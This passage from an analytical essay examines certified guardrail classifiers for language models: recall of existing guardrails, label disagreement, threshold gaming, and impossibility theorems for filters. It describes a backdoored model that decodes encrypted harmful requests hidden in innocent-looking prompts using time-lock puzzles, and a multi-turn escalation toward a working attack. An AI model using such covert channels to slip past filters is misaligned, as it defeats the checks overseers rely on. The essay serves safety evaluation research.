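They suggest broadening the construction set. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how broad it would have to be. Kang, Chen and colleagues collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including social media rules, guidance for lawyers and the EU AI Act, and extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules. They then had language models with weak safety training write examples that break each rule, along with similar examples that comply. The dataset has more than 100,000 examples, though most of the policies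 come from Western institutions and global platforms.

That is about 250 examples per category, roughly half of them harmful. Like the boxes around Llama's small clusters, a box around 125 prompts would be flat in most of the model's 4,096 dimensions and contain practically no new text, so a developer could obtain 400 UNSAT verdicts this way and cover almost nothing. Giving all 400 boxes some thickness in every direction would take at least 1.6 million harmful prompts.

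Kang and colleagues also tested 19 existing guardrails on the dataset. The table gives the recall of four of them, in percent.

| Guardrail | Messaging | Finance | EU AI Act | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 54.8 | 60.6 | 3.8 | 29.0 | 75.9 |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | 85.1 | 77.1 | 72.7 | 50.3 | 86.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 81.6 | 86.0 | 79.3 | 54.6 | 90.0 |
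| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Good results in one domain don't carry over to another, or even from one rule to another on the same platform, although some of the low figures may only mean that the developer never intended the guardrail to enforce those rules. On Instagram's policies, the guardrails' average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, so a certified hate-speech region would not be evidence that a guardrail catches impersonation.

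### Harmful text that the classifier misreads

The transformer determines both where the region R is and where each new text is represented, so its mistakes can put harmful text outside R. If it represents a threat in unfamiliar slang as small talk, the threat falls outside R and the verdict is still UNSAT. By contrast, when engineers verify an image classifier, they define the region in pixel values, so the network's mistakes cannot change it.

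The head flags everything inside a certified region, so any harmful text that the classifier misses lies outside all of these regions, and the certificate does not cover it.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a classifier has memorized its construction set. Its transformer maps every known harmful prompt to one vector, p, and all other text to another, q. The head flags p and passes q. The tightest region around the construction set is the single point p, so the verdict is UNSAT, yet the classifier misses every harmful prompt outside that set. Region recall on held-out prompts would be zero, which would expose the failure, but an ordinary recall test would expose it too.

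A prompt that the classifier misreads can affect the verdict if someone has already labeled it harmful and put it in the construction set, as with the low-scoring records among the 10,000 toxic ones. The method does not help with misreadings that nobody has noticed.

### Harm that the text does not settle

Even a perfect reading of a text is sometimes not enough to determine whether it is harmful. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) writes harm as h(T, I, C), a function of the text T, the user's intent I and the context C, which includes authorization, role and target. When the same text has a harmful use and a harmless one, a guardrail that receives only T computes the same representation for both. If R contains that representation, the certificate guarantees a false alarm on the harmless use; otherwise, it doesn't cover the harmful use.

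*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test for AI agents in businesses, includes a case of this kind. A company announces on October 9 that the largest payment a supervisor can approve will fall from $100,000 to $50,000 on November 1. On October 19, the agent should approve a request to pay $86,400, but it should refuse the same request once the lower limit is in force.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that a classifier can in principle learn to recognize harmful content from labeled outputs, because disinformation, for example, is equally harmful whoever asked for it. It argues that the harm in an action such as a payment or a deletion depends on what the user has authorized, which the output doesn't contain. If that is right, a toxicity certificate largely avoids the objection that harm depends on information outside the output.

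The distinction between content and action is less clear than that, though. The paper counts leaked secrets as content harm, but showing a password to its owner is not a leak. Toxicity can depend on context too. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two annotators needed context to judge statements that told someone to "go back to" a named region. They agreed to label ambiguous cases non-harmful. A construction set that followed this convention would leave out such statements, including those used to abuse immigrants.

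A developer can give the classifier more context by including the policy and earlier turns in its input, which seems to help. Of the 14 guardrails that Kang and colleagues considered accurate enough to compare, 12 did better on conversations than on single messages in the code domain, and 13 did in cybersecurity. But the construction set then needs conversations as well, and a certificate built from single messages does not carry over. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a conversation that begins with messages about common web vulnerabilities for an audit report, which look innocent on their own, and ends with a request for a working attack.

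### Whose labels define the region

People also disagree about harm when they all see the same text. *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms related to disability, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human raters reached 0.63 on whether prompts were harmful but averaged 0.31 on responses. They disputed 143 of 525 responses, and a fifth rater judged 57 of those harmful and 86 safe. The published percentages imply that the raters agreed on 67 harmful responses. A region built from every response that any rater considered harmful would start from 210 examples instead of those 67.

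Automated labels are not much more consistent. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, and predicts that humans would disagree more. The three automated safety judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) had pairwise agreement scores between 0.47 and 0.66.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports milder disagreement. Several people rated each of 225 prompts on a four-point scale, and those who disagreed were usually only one step apart. But one step can separate "uncertain safe" from "uncertain harmful", so even a small disagreement can leave it unclear whether a prompt belongs in a construction set.

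Disagreement over labels affects averages less than it affects regions. *RAG-Safety-Bench* reports that overall trends stayed broadly consistent across its judges despite their disagreements. But the most extreme prompts set a box's limits, so one disputed prompt can move a side. If annotators dispute 10% of 10,000 prompts, there are 1,000 chances for that to happen. Two teams could label the same prompts, draw different regions and get opposite verdicts on the same classifier, even though both proofs are correct.

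### A classifier that flags everything

A classifier that flags every text satisfies the flagging premise on any region. Lowering the threshold can turn a SAT verdict into an UNSAT one but never the reverse.

A developer can certify any box without improving the classifier. Every box has a finite lowest logit, so the developer can move the threshold below that value or raise the bias b enough to bring the lowest logit above the threshold. In the three-prompt example, the box along the original axes had a lowest logit of −1 and was SAT at a threshold of 0. Changing the bias from 2 to 3.5 raises the lowest logit to 0.5, which certifies the box but leaves the head's ranking of all texts unchanged.

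Lowering the threshold also improves the probabilistic certificates. BERT reached its coverage of 1.00 only at the pessimistic threshold, where it blocks about ten times as many harmless records as at the optimal one. Certifying the single boxes would probably mean blocking even more, because a threshold low enough to include their extreme corners could block nearly everything.

Overblocking can also cause harm. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) points out that withholding permissible information can prevent people from recognizing a danger or correcting a flaw in the policy.

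### Adding a requirement for harmless text

A natural remedy is to draw another region, S, around harmless prompts and require the head to pass every point in it. The corner formula works here with maximums in place of minimums. The classifier meets both requirements exactly when

lowest logit in R > t ≥ highest logit in S

A classifier that flags everything now fails. Raising the bias no longer helps, because it raises the lowest logit in R and the highest logit in S by the same amount. A working threshold exists only if the lowest logit in R is above the highest in S, which depends on the weights and the regions.

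None of the three toxicity classifiers could pass this test with regions that contain their evaluation records. Each has an AUC below 1, so some harmless record scores at least as high as a harmful one, and no threshold can classify both correctly.

The regions may also overlap. No classifier can satisfy both requirements at a shared point, because it would have to flag and pass the same vector. If we add two harmless prompts at (0, 2) and (1, 3) to the three-prompt example, their logits are −2 and −3, so the head classifies all five prompts correctly. But the box around the harmless prompts touches the original harmful box at (1, 2), where there is no prompt, so no classifier can satisfy both requirements with these boxes. If we use convex hulls instead, the lowest harmful logit is 1 and the highest harmless logit is −2, so the head satisfies both.

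A tighter shape removes that overlap, but other overlaps come from the texts themselves. GPT-2's harmful box contained many harmless records, so it overlaps any S that includes those records. Text that is harmful in one context and harmless in another belongs in both regions, whatever their shapes.

The extra requirement does not establish membership either. The memorizing classifier passes it because it gives all harmless text the vector q. Limiting false alarms on a random sample of harmless prompts would also rule out the flag-everything classifier, and it would avoid contradictory requirements because it allows some mistakes.

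### Theorems about what filters cannot do

Even a better classifier may not make membership true. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no fast filter can do this for every language model. They assume that the model is untrusted, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that harmless prompts come from a source G with plenty of variety. The filter must also let most of G's prompts through, so it cannot simply block everything.

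For every model M and every such source G, there exist an altered model M′ and a source of adversarial prompts G′ such that every sufficiently fast filter rejects prompts from G and G′ at rates that differ by at most a small amount δ. The same M′ and G′ work against all of these filters. A filter that passes 99% of the innocent prompts from G must therefore pass at least 99% − δ of the adversarial prompts from G′. M′ behaves like M on nearly all innocent prompts, but when it receives a prompt from G′, it responds as M would to a harmful request hidden in that prompt.

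The proof relies on the random bits a language model uses to choose words. Ball and colleagues design a way of choosing words that lets M′ recover those bits from the text. G′ replaces the random bits with an encrypted harmful request. Encrypted bits look random, so the resulting text looks like an ordinary prompt from G. M′ recovers the bits, decrypts the request and answers it.

The filter must not be able to decrypt it too, so the key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. Nobody knows a fast way to do this without the prime factors of n, which the puzzle's creator knows.

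For example, if n = 77, r = 3 and t = 10, squaring r ten times modulo 77 gives 4. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can reduce the exponent 2¹⁰ modulo 6 × 10 = 60, which gives 4, and then compute 3⁴ = 81, which is 4 modulo 77. Real puzzles use numbers far too large to factor, and M′ has time to do all t squarings while the filter doesn't.

Ball and colleagues prove related results under other assumptions.

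| What the filter checks | Assumption | Filters defeated | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | Those much faster than the model | None beyond the altered model |
| Prompts | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time | The attacker and the model share a secret key |
| Prompts | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time | The model has a public key that the attacker uses |
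| Outputs | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | All efficient ones, including some slower than the model | The proof also chooses the definition of harm |

The proof about outputs defines harm through a hidden message that only a very long computation can reveal. It therefore shows that some kinds of harm would be infeasible to check for, but it gives no reason to think that slurs or weapons instructions are among them.

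A test of whether a prompt falls inside R is itself a filter. If that test is fast enough for the theorem about prompts to apply, the adversarial prompts fall inside R about as often as innocent ones do. A region that excludes nearly all innocent text would therefore exclude nearly all of these harmful prompts too, and the verifier could still return UNSAT for that region.

But the theorem proves only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues built M′ to decode hidden requests, and they accept that its behavior is contrived. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a given guardrail misses a plainly worded request sent to an ordinary model. They answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real before, as when attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts in 2016. That precedent is a good reason to be wary of relying on filters around an untrusted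 model, but it isn't evidence that current models decode hidden requests.

They also conclude that safety "cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals", but the proof rules out only an external filter that works for every model. The limit on fast filters also doesn't cover probes like Anthropic's, which read vectors that the protected model produces during the slow computation.

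*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* has a similar scope. Under its assumptions, whether a perfect guardrail exists depends only on the policy, so building a better guard cannot make a perfect one possible. But its results do not rule out an average error arbitrarily close to zero, and a guardrail can still be accurate enough for ordinary use.

### A claimed minimum rate of harm

Dutt and colleagues make a broader claim about filters that may query the model at most q times per prompt before selecting an output. They assume that safety training makes harmful responses less likely but never reduces the probability of any response to zero. Under this assumption, they state that for each q there is a constant c above zero such that every such filter has a harmful output rate of at least c.

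This is false if the filter can refuse, because a filter that always refuses has a harmful rate of zero. It is true if the filter must return one of the responses it samples, for a reason the paper doesn't give. If each response to a prompt has a probability p of being harmful, all q samples are harmful with probability p^q, and the filter then has no safe response to return. With p = 0.1 and q = 16, that probability is 10⁻¹⁶, so the minimum harmful rate is above zero but has no practical importance.

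The paper's supporting theorems have only proof sketches. One, which resembles the results of Ball and colleagues, is that if one-way functions exist, there are models whose harmful responses no efficient filter can fully remove. Another gives a minimum proportional to d/m, where d measures how complex the harmful set can be and m is the number of queries. This minimum shrinks towards zero as the filter makes more queries.

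In their experiments, the rate of harmful responses leveled off as the number of samples grew. With a filter that picks the lowest-risk response, the rate for Llama 3.2 3B was 42% with one sample, 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For the largest model in the comparison, with 120 billion parameters, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%.

The failures probably occur because some prompts draw harmful responses almost every time or because the filter often picks badly, not because of the limit on queries. If every response had an independent 42% chance of being harmful and the filter could recognize a safe one, 16 samples would leave about one failure in a million. The filter ranked responses by keywords, and the harm labels also came from a keyword-based rule. Dutt and colleagues say their results are not definitive lower bounds and do not show that alignment is impossible.

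### Uses for a partial certificate

Kezins and colleagues argue that their certificates make safety guarantees auditable and reproducible without changing the deployed classifier. A developer could use this even if they could not prove membership.

One use is to catch regressions. Kang and colleagues compared four versions of LlamaGuard on Instagram's policies and found that the average F1 score across 23 categories rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, but the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 in the last upgrade. A separate region for each category could reveal such a loss if the developer changed only the head or the threshold, because the representations would stay the same. The change in each region's lowest logit would measure how much margin that category had gained or lost.

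Retraining the transformer changes its representations, so the developer has to redraw the regions, and the old and new verdicts then apply to different regions. A fixed set of labeled prompts is simpler and can be used both before and after retraining.

Comparing classifiers runs into the same difficulty. BERT's box and Llama's box lie in different spaces, so their verdicts have no common scale. The developer could instead count how many harmful prompts from a shared held-out set fall inside each classifier's certified regions. These counts are comparable because they refer to texts, but the developer would also have to count the harmless prompts that fall inside to tell whether the regions are too broad.

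The most persuasive argument for certification is that it forces the developer to write down what "harmful" means. Outsiders cannot check a promise to block harmful text, but they can read a construction set, dispute its labels and notice if it contains nothing about self-harm. They can also ask for region recall in each category, so that the membership premise is measured rather than silently assumed.

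Kezins and colleagues warn that verification results could help attackers who have access to the model's weights, and recommend treating the results for each deployed model as sensitive. A developer who follows this advice could still publish the categories and the region recall for each, and let an independent auditor examine the prompts and regions in private.
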